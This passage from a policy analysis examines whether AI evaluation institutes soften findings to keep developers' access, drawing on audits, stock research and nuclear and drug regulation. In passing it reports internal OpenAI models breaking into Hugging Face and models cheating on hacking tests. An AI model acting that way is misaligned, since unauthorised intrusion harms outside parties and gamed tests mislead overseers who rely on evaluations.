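The institute and Anthropic had worked closely on the case and shared findings. Under their agreement, a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, and a larger group could read versions with sensitive details removed. Anthropic therefore knew a good deal about the findings in advance, but it isn't public whether it could ask for changes. The institute also shared the transcripts with METR so METR could do its own review.

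### How much stays unpublished

These reports show that the UK institute can publish findings that hurt its partners, but they don't show how often it keeps such findings private.

| Report | Models | Partner? | When the report appeared | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both institutes, November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Yes | After release | Mildly adverse |
| Both institutes, December 2024 | o1 | Yes | After release | Mild |
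| US centre, September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | No | After release | Severe |
| UK institute, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | After limited release | Partly flattering |
| UK institute, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Yes | After release | Flattering on ability, adverse on safeguards |
| Both institutes, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | No | After launch, before release of the weights | Unflattering on ability, reassuring on risk |
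| UK institute, August 2026 | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | After release | Severe, mainly for Anthropic |
| UK institute, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | After release | Severe |
| UK institute, October 2026 | Mythos 5 and seven others | Yes | After release | Severe for Anthropic |
| UK institute, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra | Yes | After release | Supports OpenAI's own rating |

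The UK institute says it had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025. Of the posts it had listed by then, three name the models tested in their title or summary: the two joint reports and a November 2025 post about possible misalignment in three Claude models. Together they cover five models, or at most one in six of those studied. The institute published six more such posts in 2026, up to late October.

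This comparison is rough because the institute has published other results in research papers, or in reports that combine many models. In July 2026, for example, it reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Developers also put some of its results in their system cards. But a customer looking for the institute's findings on a particular model will usually find no report devoted to that model.

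The gap between evaluations completed and reports published is wider at the US centre. It had counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but only a handful of published reports carry its name. The centre doesn't say how many of the unpublished evaluations found something serious or why it didn't publish them. Classified testing probably accounts for some. Its report on Kimi K3 seems to have been one of the last before it stopped publishing that summer.

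The clearest pattern in the table is that the institutes publish their findings after a model's release. An earlier report would reveal an unannounced product, so it's hard to see how a voluntary arrangement could work otherwise. The developer hears about problems in time to fix them, which may well do more good than a public report. But customers and governments elsewhere learn of the findings only when the model is already in use, and by then a damaging report harms the developer less.

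Outsiders cannot judge whether the published reports are milder than the unpublished ones. The unpublished evaluations may have found nothing new, which would give a small team with limited time little reason to write them up. The institutes could settle much of this question by publishing a list of every model they test, with dates but without results.

### Whether a developer has blocked a finding

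There is no publicly known case of a developer stopping either institute from publishing a finding, or withdrawing access because of one. The closest possible example is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK institute Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, four weeks after the incident report. The other evidence about that month suggests that the White House was the reason for that decision.

The October investigation adds to that evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, with the filters against hacking switched off and full access to the models' written reasoning. Anthropic would have had to supply this kind of access itself. So within weeks of the institute's most damaging report on one of Anthropic's models, the company was giving the same researchers deep access to the successors, for an investigation likely to embarrass it again.

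This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic punishes those who report bad news, at least when the news is already public and the company is investigating the same incident. It is weaker evidence about findings that were never made public. If a developer persuaded an institute to drop a finding from a pre-release test, neither would have a reason to announce it, and the confidentiality rules that protect the developer's secrets would also cover the conversation.

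## Does dependence make reviewers softer? Evidence from audits and stock research

The institutes' published reports can't show whether dependence on developers makes the institutes softer reviewers. The question is easier to study in pollution audits and stock research, where researchers have checked reviewers' reports against independent measurements or followed thousands of reviewers over many years.

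### The argument step by step

The case against voluntary access runs as follows:

1. A reviewer values its future access to a developer's models.
2. The developer can withdraw that access.
3. The developer is more likely to withdraw it after bad news than after good news.
4. The reviewer therefore softens bad news, delays it or leaves it out.

Even a conscientious tester might tone down one report to keep the access needed to find dangerous abilities in the next ten models. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in admitted to a similar worry, although OpenAI wasn't paying them.

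Fear of retaliation can soften a review even if the developer never retaliates. So the lack of any known retaliation against either institute could mean that developers are tolerant, or that the institutes held back reports that would have provoked them.

### A simple model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real reviewer. A reviewer has an adverse finding and must decide whether to publish it. Four quantities matter:

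- B is the benefit of publishing, as the reviewer sees it. It includes the good that the report does for the public and for the reviewer's reputation.
- p is the chance that publishing will cost the reviewer its access.
- V is the value of access in each later period, for instance each new generation of models.
- d is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the reviewer cares about the next period compared with this one.

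Access in the next period is worth dV today, access in the period after that is worth d²V, and so on. The whole series adds up to V × d/(1−d). The reviewer stands to lose this sum with probability p, so it publishes only if

B > p × V × d/(1−d)

With V = 1 and d = 0.8, all future access is worth 4. If p = 0.5, the threshold is 2, and the reviewer keeps quiet about any finding with a benefit below 2. If a law guarantees access, p and the threshold are both 0, so the reviewer publishes every finding that has any benefit.

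Reviewers can also publish a milder version of a report. Suppose a reviewer values its access at 4. Publishing the full report has a benefit of 3 and a 50% chance of losing access, while publishing the milder one has a benefit of 2 and a 10% chance. After subtracting the expected loss, the full report is worth 3 − 2 = 1 and the milder one 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, so the reviewer publishes the milder one. It would publish the full report if the only alternative were silence, which is worth 0. It would also do so if its access were guaranteed, because the full report would then be worth 3 and the milder one 2.

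Access is worth less to a reviewer that may lose it anyway, which makes the reviewer bolder. Suppose a foreign government has a one in four chance of cutting the reviewer off in each period, whatever the reviewer publishes. The effective discount factor then falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the threshold from 2 to 0.75. After September 2026, the UK institute had some reason to think it was in this position.

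### Making it costly to shut a reviewer out

Bad publicity can lower p, as a law can. Suppose a developer's gain from getting rid of an awkward reviewer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and the harm from bad publicity is 5. The developer shuts the reviewer out only when the gain is larger than the harm, which happens half the time, so p is 0.5.

Now suppose the government publishes the names of developers that refuse access, and this adds 3 to the cost. The developer then shuts the reviewer out only when its gain is above 8. This lowers p to 0.2 and reduces the reviewer's threshold from 2 to 0.8.

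A credible threat of legislation works the same way. If shutting out a reviewer makes a burdensome law 10 percentage points more likely, and that law would cost the developer 20, the expected cost of shutting the reviewer out rises by another 2, to 10. That equals the largest possible gain, so p falls to 0. In principle, a voluntary arrangement can therefore protect a reviewer as well as a statute does.

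In practice, British ministers made little use of either form of pressure. Naming a developer also works only when its refusal is visible, and a late delivery can use up most of a reviewer's time without any refusal.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that a reviewer's incentives change its reports comes from a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

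Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had been required to file a yearly audit with the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. Even so, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial.

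The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
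4. In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The engineers also repeated some readings at factories under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

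Under the new system, a false report of this kind was 80% less likely, but the auditors' readings for airborne particles still clustered below the limit more than they should have.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a factory met the limit when auditing under the new system, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. The factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with almost all of the drop coming from the dirtiest ones. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above it.

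The trial made all four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Auditors' reported pollution readings jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise that step. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries, and that over a longer period the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors.

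The Gujarat auditors depended on fees and competed with rivals who would sell a clean report for less. A government institute is in a very different position because it doesn't depend on payments from developers. The White House accord of September 2026 is a closer match, since each company hires its own external auditor. The law required Gujarat's factories to submit to audits, and the auditors still lied for them, so requiring reviews by law doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the company picks and pays the reviewer.

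Repeat checks are harder to arrange for AI. An engineer can measure a chimney again without relying on the first auditor, but a second tester of an unreleased model needs access from the same developer and may be just as anxious to keep that access. The UK institute partly worked around this by giving METR the transcripts of the July incident for a separate review.

### What bad ratings cost stock analysts

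Stock analysts are closer to AI testers because they too can lose access to the companies they assess. An analyst at a brokerage firm forecasts companies' earnings and advises investors whether to buy, hold or sell the shares. The companies' managers have information that would improve the forecasts, and they can choose which analysts to talk to.

Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, tested whether managers gave more information to analysts who praised their companies. The researchers couldn't observe private conversations, so they measured how the accuracy of an analyst's earnings forecasts changed, relative to other analysts', after the analyst issued a new recommendation. If managers reward praise with information, forecasts should improve more for analysts who upgrade a company than for those who downgrade it.

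In roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002, analysts who upgraded improved more. The University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006) lists ways managers could shut an analyst out: barring them from meetings, cancelling appointments, ignoring phone calls and refusing to answer their questions on conference calls.

The upgrading analysts' advantage in forecasting probably came from managers rather than from the analysts' own research. Regulation Fair Disclosure, or Regulation FD, took effect in the United States on 23 October 2000. It prohibits managers from giving important non-public information to selected people, such as favoured analysts. Chen and Matsumoto found the advantage before the rule but no statistical evidence of it afterwards, whereas an analyst's own research should have helped just as much after the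 rule. However, the data after the rule cover only about 20 months, so the study could have missed a smaller effect.

Analysts also seem to have adapted to what managers wanted. In *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, Ke and Yu (2006) studied forecasts from 1983 to June 2000, before the rule. They looked for analysts whose forecasts started above the company's actual earnings and fell to or below them just before the earnings announcement. This pattern suits managers because the early optimism supports the share price and the company can then meet or beat the final forecast. It especially helps executives who plan to sell shares after the announcement.

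Analysts who followed this pattern scored about 6.5 points higher for accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100 with an average of 50. They were also less likely to lose their jobs. About 15% of analysts lost their jobs in a given year, and issuing one standard deviation more of these forecasts was associated with a reduction of about one percentage point in that rate. Both links were stronger at companies whose insiders were selling heavily. Analysts who were optimistic throughout got no such benefit.

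This is a correlation, and good analysts might produce the pattern without currying favour. Ke and Yu therefore controlled for the accuracy of each analyst's first forecast, and the link with accuracy remained. They couldn't see why analysts left, so they counted anyone who disappeared from the data or moved to a smaller firm as fired, though some may have left for better offers.

If Ke and Yu are right, an analyst could please managers through the timing of a forecast without openly praising the company. A search for flattering language would miss this kind of softness. An AI review may be soft in the same way if a blunt report arrives after the model's launch, although such a delay can also have innocent reasons.

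### What companies could still do after Regulation FD

Regulation FD stopped managers from sharing information privately with favoured analysts, but they could still choose who asked questions on public conference calls about company results. Although everyone on the call hears the answers, the analyst who asks still benefits, because the answer may complete an analysis that no one else has.

*Evidence of management discrimination among analysts during earnings conference calls* (Mayew, 2008) examined transcripts of calls held after the rule took effect. Analysts with more favourable current recommendations were more likely to get a question in. Analysts who had downgraded the company took part less afterwards, but only if they weren't prestigious. *Playing Favorites*, which also studied earnings calls, found that companies that called mostly on optimistic analysts tended to do worse later,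 as one would expect if they were keeping bad news out of the calls.

Managers also kept meeting analysts at investor conferences hosted by brokerages. Green, Jame, Markov and Subasi found in *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (2014) that brokerages that hosted these conferences issued more accurate and timely forecasts than those that didn't.

A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from giving friendly reviewers more access than critical ones. It would have to cover more than the model, since a developer could also reward a reviewer with extra days, a version without refusals or interviews with helpful staff. Developers could still comply by giving every reviewer very little access. They also can't publish dangerous details the way a company publishes its earnings, so the rule would have to guarantee equal treatment within a small group of vetted reviewers.

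### How far this applies to a government institute

A large company may have 20 or more analysts following it, and few people notice when it stops giving one of them access. Very few organisations test frontier models before release, so an exclusion is easier to notice. When Anthropic left the UK institute out of the launch of Mythos 5.1, the news was public within about a week. Retaliation is therefore riskier for a developer than for an ordinary listed company.

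On the other hand, a tester who loses access loses more than an analyst whom managers ignore. The analyst can still read the company's accounts and listen to its earnings calls, but the tester has far less to work with if the model is unreleased.

A government institute also gains more from publishing than an analyst does. Its job is to warn the public, and its ministers will take the blame if it misses a danger. The UK institute's reports of August and September 2026 suggest this benefit can outweigh the risk to its access. But a public mission doesn't always bring financial independence. Drug companies, for example, pay fees to the agency that approves their products.

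Standing can help an institute in other ways. The British government could negotiate with Washington on its institute's behalf. Mayew's result for prestigious analysts also suggests that standing helps. But Ke and Yu found that the analysts who gave managers the forecasts they liked were more often experienced, highly ranked and employed by large firms. They attribute this to managers preferring to cooperate with analysts whom investors listen to. A well-known institute may be harder to punish but also more worth courting, for instance with early access and flattering joint announcements.

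There doesn't appear to be a comparable study of AI reviewers. Researchers could do one if developers or institutes published when reviewers received each model, how long before launch, and which version they received. They could then see whether a developer delivers its next model later, or in a more restricted form, after a harsh report. With so few developers, they would need years of data, and they would have to exclude interruptions in access that had other causes, such as the reported White House request of September 2026.

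## The nuclear regulator: inspectors on site and reports open by default

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's commercial reactors, and it can enter a plant without relying on the power company's goodwill. It is a federal agency led by five commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. A company's managers may stop returning calls from a stock analyst who annoys them, but a reactor operator that stopped answering the NRC would be breaking the law and could have to shut down.

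Operators pay most of the NRC's budget through fees, but unlike the factories in Gujarat, they can't choose their inspector or withhold payment after a bad report.

### Why operators comply

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it illegal to run a commercial reactor without a licence. The NRC can revoke, suspend or modify that licence for cause, and a reactor that isn't running earns nothing. This gives the operator a strong reason to answer even questions it thinks are pointless.

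An NRC licence requires its holder to provide information and admit inspectors. AI developers in the United States and Britain don't need a licence to train or release a model, so officials there have no licence to suspend if a developer doesn't answer them.

### How the NRC gets information

The NRC gets most of what it knows without having to threaten anyone. Its powers run from routine reports to entry:

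1. The operator keeps records and reports events. It has to phone in the most serious ones within an hour and others within four or eight hours.
2. The operator volunteers bad news. If it identifies information with significant implications for public safety, it must notify the NRC within two working days, even if nobody asked.
3. The operator answers written questions under oath. Under a rule known as 50.54(f), the NRC can at any time demand sworn statements that help it decide whether to change, suspend or revoke the licence. It must usually write down its reasons first, unless it is checking that the plant complies with its existing licence terms.
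4. The NRC issues a subpoena. It can order any person to testify or produce documents, and a court can punish refusal.
5. Inspectors go in and look at the plant and its records for themselves.

The NRC's rule 50.9, *Completeness and accuracy of information*, requires whatever the operator provides to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". "Material" roughly means capable of influencing the regulator's decision. An honest mistake can break the rule, and so can an accurate answer that omits material information. The duty also covers records that the operator must keep but may never send.

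Lying to a federal agency is a crime with or without an oath. The NRC says the main purpose of the oath is to make the signer more aware of the legal obligation to tell the truth.

### An office inside the plant

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, government employees who work there every day. Under rule 50.70, the operator gives them a free office, and the NRC suggests about 250 square feet for a site with one reactor. The office must have full access to the plant and be private enough that nobody outside can see or overhear what happens in it.

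The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives the inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees, once they have shown identification and met the same security and radiation rules. The operator's staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. However, the NRC accepted in a 1980 legal opinion that operators could require an escort for visiting inspectors in vital or radioactive areas, though not elsewhere.

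Workers can speak to inspectors in private, and the law forbids the operator from punishing them for it. Under OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo Research, by contrast, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview. Charnock and colleagues cite the NRC's rule as a precedent for embedded assessments at AI developers, though those assessments still require the developer's consent.

Inspectors who spend years in the same building as the people they inspect may become too friendly with them, so the NRC normally reassigns inspectors after seven years at most.

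### What refusal or a false answer costs

The Atomic Energy Act allows civil fines of up to $100,000 per violation per day, and inflation adjustments had raised the maximum to more than $350,000 by 2025. Wilful violations can bring up to two years in prison, and false statements to a federal agency can bring up to five years. The NRC can also ban individuals from working in the industry.

A large reactor can earn more in a day than the maximum fine for one violation, so a shutdown order is the more serious threat. The NRC can make such an order effective immediately when safety requires it, but someone at the agency has to decide that the evidence justifies the order.

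### Public unless there is a reason to withhold

After an inspection, the NRC sends the operator a report and usually puts it in a public online database. The operator can dispute a finding, but it can't stop publication. The NRC colour-codes findings by their importance to safety, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red.

Rule 2.390 sets out what the NRC may withhold, mainly trade secrets, personal information, classified material, certain investigation records and details of plant security. An operator can ask the NRC to keep a document confidential for commercial reasons, and the NRC decides whether to do so. The operator must make the request when it submits the document and include a sworn explanation of the harm that disclosure would do.

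A nuclear operator has to persuade a regulator that each secret deserves protection, whereas OpenAI decided what to redact in the August 2026 review of the Hugging Face break-in.

Security inspections are the main exception. The NRC keeps most of their details private because a list of weaknesses in a plant's defences would help an attacker.

### Davis-Besse, 2001 to 2002

In early 2001 inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the nozzles through which control rods pass into the reactor vessel. A nozzle that cracked all the way round could break off and let cooling water escape. On 3 August the NRC sent a bulletin to the operators of similar reactors, demanding sworn answers under 50.54(f) about how they had inspected their nozzles and what they planned to do next. Operators of the plants most prone to cracking were to inspect by 31 December or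 explain why waiting was safe.

One of these plants was Davis-Besse in Ohio, run by a subsidiary of the power company FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown, in the spring of 2002. Its answers that autumn suggested that workers had seen most of the vessel's lid clearly during earlier shutdowns. In fact, deposits of boric acid, a chemical in the cooling water, had covered part of the lid, and workers hadn't fully removed them.

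NRC staff weren't convinced that waiting was safe, and in November they drafted an order to shut the reactor by the end of the year. FirstEnergy offered to shut it down on 16 February instead, about six weeks earlier than planned. The NRC accepted and never issued the order.

In March 2002 workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a cavity beside it about the size of an American football. Leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick and not designed for the purpose, held back the cooling water, which was at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

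The penalties came years later. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, then its largest. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and acknowledged that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC. Juries convicted two former employees, who received probation. The plant stayed shut for two years, and repairs and replacement power cost about $600 million, far more than the fines.

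The company's false answers explain part of the failure. Staff might well have issued the order if they had known how little of the lid anyone had inspected. But an order in December would have revealed the cavity only about two months sooner, when the acid had already been corroding the lid for years.

The NRC had inspectors at the plant during those years. Rust and boric acid kept clogging the filters of radiation monitors near the reactor, and the inspectors knew about it. The industry had known since the 1980s that boric acid could corrode steel. An NRC task force later concluded that the agency had failed to put together the information it already had. The NRC's published ratings of the plant had been good until the discovery.

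The NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, criticised the decision to drop the order more harshly, concluding in December 2002 that the NRC had made it largely to reduce FirstEnergy's financial losses. He also found that staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before shutting a plant, although the law let them act when they lacked reasonable assurance that it was safe. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism and defended the staff's judgement that running the plant for a few more weeks was an acceptable risk.

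Even on Meserve's account, the NRC had all the legal power it needed but chose to negotiate. An AI regulator could face a similar choice over a launch date, with incomplete evidence and a developer pointing out what each week of delay costs.

### The accident study that stayed in the drawer

Before 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957 it published a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, which estimated that a worst-case reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. In 1964 it had Brookhaven update the study, because Congress would soon reconsider a law that limited companies' liability for such accidents.

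The AEC hoped that better safety systems would make the results more reassuring. But companies were now planning much larger reactors, and the researchers again assumed that the safety barriers failed. Their worst-case estimate rose to about 45,000 deaths. Industry representatives who discussed the work with the AEC opposed publication.

The AEC never published the update. In June 1965 it wrote to Congress's atomic energy committee that the consequences might in some circumstances be substantially worse than the 1957 estimate, but it didn't give the figure. The working papers became public only in 1973, after critics threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

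The AEC had a reasonable objection to the figure. Nobody could yet calculate how likely such an accident was, so readers might have mistaken an extreme case for a prediction. But the 1957 study had the same problem, and the AEC had published it with an explanation.

No company could have blocked the update or cut off the AEC's access as punishment. The AEC was reluctant to publish because it wanted the industry to grow. A government AI institute with full legal powers might be just as reluctant if its ministers were trying to attract AI companies. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, partly because it both promoted and regulated the industry, and made the new NRC the regulator.

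### The reforms since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and decide on reactor licences within 18 months. The White House said the orders he signed that day would not remove any commissioner, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Three weeks later Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause.

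The other commissioners may reasonably wonder whether they could lose their jobs over an unwelcome decision. Acharya (2026) reports in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* that the NRC's current chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended the agency's autonomy while arguing that demand for electricity requires faster licensing.

Congress had also asked for more efficient inspections, in a law with support from both parties, the ADVANCE Act of 2024. In February 2026 NRC staff proposed the largest cut since the present inspection system began in 2000. These are the yearly inspection hours for a typical site with two reactors, from King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*:

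| Area | Before | Proposed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Performance data, problem-solving and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The commissioners approved most of this on 25 March, with two changes recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). They set a 175-hour engineering inspection for every three years rather than every year. They also kept a team inspection of how well operators find and fix their own problems, which staff had wanted to drop, but made it smaller and less frequent. The total cut may therefore differ somewhat from the 38% staff calculated, though the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) repeats that figure.

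Evidence supports cutting back inspections. Events that could have led towards a serious accident fell by about 60% over 25 years, and since 2020 emergency reactor shutdowns have occurred at about half their early rate, according to King. Staff also found that some inspections rarely turned anything up, but acknowledged that with less inspection they might miss hidden faults or be slower to notice a plant's decline.

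Commissioner Matthew Marzano opposed judging an inspection by how serious its findings are. Engineering inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing, he argued, so they should find problems while they are still small (Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014*). Davis-Besse lends his argument some support, because the plant's ratings looked fine while the lid was corroding. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", including some significant safety problems.

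#### Fewer findings in public reports

The NRC has also raised the threshold for recording a problem as an inspection finding. A fault now generally has to have had some "actual impact". A mistake that causes an unplanned shutdown counts, but one that might make a future shutdown more likely is usually minor. Minor problems are not findings under the guidance that took effect on 18 May, according to *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

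Operators must still fix minor problems, but the public may not hear about them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell, who voted for the new threshold, wrote that a "not-yet-known fraction" of the deficiencies once recorded in inspection reports would now appear only in operators' own files (Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*). Marzano asked staff to keep information about repairs in the public reports, which he said they had already planned to do.

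The new threshold should reduce the inconsistency in inspectors' decisions, which had been a problem for years. But it may also hide early warnings. Clogged filters and uncleaned deposits at a plant like Davis-Besse could count as minor until somebody showed that they had affected safety equipment.

Outsiders know about these disagreements because the NRC published the staff proposal and the commissioners' votes, although it withheld a formal objection by its own staff. They may learn less about future changes. Staff can now make many of them without the commissioners' approval and announce them in internal notes that the NRC doesn't always release, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

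#### More reliance on operators and a smaller NRC

Operators are also getting a larger role in testing their own security. In "force-on-force" drills, a mock attack team tries to reach vital equipment. The NRC has led these drills, but it will phase out that role by 2028 and then observe drills led by operators, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Until then, operators can write the detailed scenario themselves, using targets and attack methods that the NRC selects. Operators may write easier tests for themselves, although the NRC still reviews the scenarios.

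Under a change from January, problems rated white no longer count against a plant in its overall assessment if the operator finds them itself (Safford (2026), in *Staff Requirements*). This may make operators more candid. The NRC still checks that the operator has fixed the problems.

The NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to government auditors' figures cited in Freedom Bunker's opinion piece *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026). Most of the people the auditors asked weren't worried about safety. Crowell was worried, and told a congressional hearing in May that the NRC had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC reported that seven resident inspectors' offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, though that was better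 than in earlier years.

The NRC has also reduced outside scrutiny of its own work. On 17 November it published a rule that limits its independent committee of safety experts mostly to the reviews the law requires, focusing on "novel or noteworthy" issues. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). In licensing disputes starting on or after 3 December 2026, NRC staff no longer have to compile a file of relevant documents for the other parties, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

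In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators questioned whether the NRC had studied how all these changes together would affect safety and the agency's independence. They counted 27 new rulemakings. The commissioners have asked staff to assess the inspection changes, with a target date of December 2028, and said the NRC could increase inspections again if safety performance declined significantly.

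The reforms have so far changed how the NRC uses its powers more than the powers themselves. The right to immediate access was still in the rules in February 2026 (CustomsMobile), and the NRC's new rules for advanced reactors include the power to demand sworn answers (eCFR, *Information requests*). However, the NRC hasn't decided whether those reactors need resident inspectors. In July it also proposed a broad rewrite of its older reactor rules (*Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*), which could change the wording of the existing duties.

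## The drug regulator: no approval without the data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seldom has to demand data about a new drug, because a company can't sell the drug until it has submitted evidence that satisfies the agency. The NRC requests sworn answers from operators whose reactors are already running and earning money, but a drug company earns nothing from an unapproved drug, so it has a strong reason to answer quickly.

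The approval requirement came in two stages. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. In September 1960 the company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60-day period. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application a few months later.

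In 1962, Congress changed the law so that companies also had to prove that a drug works, and could no longer sell it just because the FDA had not responded. The American AI Security Act, the House bill of November 2026, is closer to the 1938 rule because a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline.

Kelsey hadn't kept all thalidomide out of the country. Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, officially for testing, which didn't then require the FDA's permission. At least 17 American children were born with defects linked to the drug. The 1962 law therefore gave the FDA control over human trials as well as sales.

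### From the first trial to the decision

A new drug now goes through these steps:

1. The company asks to begin human trials. It submits its laboratory and animal results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. The trial may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
2. The company reports problems as the trial runs. It has 15 days to report a serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or 7 days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. The FDA can impose a "clinical hold", an order that stops a trial or prevents it from starting. Missing information is sufficient grounds if the agency can't judge the risk without it.
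3. The company applies for approval. It must include full reports of its studies, including the ones that went badly, and data on individual patients, so that the FDA's statisticians can redo the analysis.
4. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the agency can refuse to file it.
5. The FDA reviews the evidence, usually aiming to finish in a further six or ten months, and sometimes consults outside experts at a public meeting. It either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter". This is a refusal that describes the application's deficiencies and may recommend how to fix them, as FDA's *Complete Response Letters* explains.

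The requirement for full reports greatly changes what the agency sees. In 2008 Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published. The files covered 74 trials, of which the FDA considered 38 positive. Journals had published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive, and only 3 appeared as negative. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, whereas the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

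People who rely on an AI developer's system card are in much the same position as those doctors.

Some proposals for licensing AI models borrow from this system. An approval requirement that applied only to sales would not have covered the internal OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Drug law deals with the equivalent danger at the first step, before anyone outside the laboratory takes the drug.

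### Inspections and requests for records

A drug company runs its own trials and makes the drug in its own factories, so the FDA needs a way to verify the company's paperwork. Section 704 of the drug act lets FDA inspectors enter factories, warehouses and laboratories at reasonable times, after presenting their credentials and a written notice. Charnock and colleagues list drug manufacturing among the industries where onsite review is already common.

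Inspectors at a prescription drug plant can examine equipment, materials, processes and records. The law excludes financial data, prices, most sales and personnel data, and some research data. Before they leave, they give managers a written list of any objectionable conditions they saw. Inspectors don't have an office at the plant, and years can pass between visits.

Inspectors also visit the hospitals and clinics that run trials, where they can compare patients' original records with the data the company submitted.

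Since 2012 the FDA has also been able to request a drug factory's records before an inspection or instead of one. The company has to comply and pay for the copies. The agency used this power heavily when the Covid-19 pandemic stopped most travel, and Congress extended it in 2022 to sites that run trials. The FDA may also ask for a live video tour, but a company can legally decline.

Records requests cost less than inspections, but a company that falsifies its records can send the falsified copies. In late 2022, inspectors at a plant in India run by the generic manufacturer Intas found plastic bags full of torn-up documents, which the company would not have sent in response to a records request. Intas then halted production, which contributed to a severe American shortage of the cancer drug cisplatin, and the FDA had to weigh the unreliable records against the risk of patients going without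 treatment.

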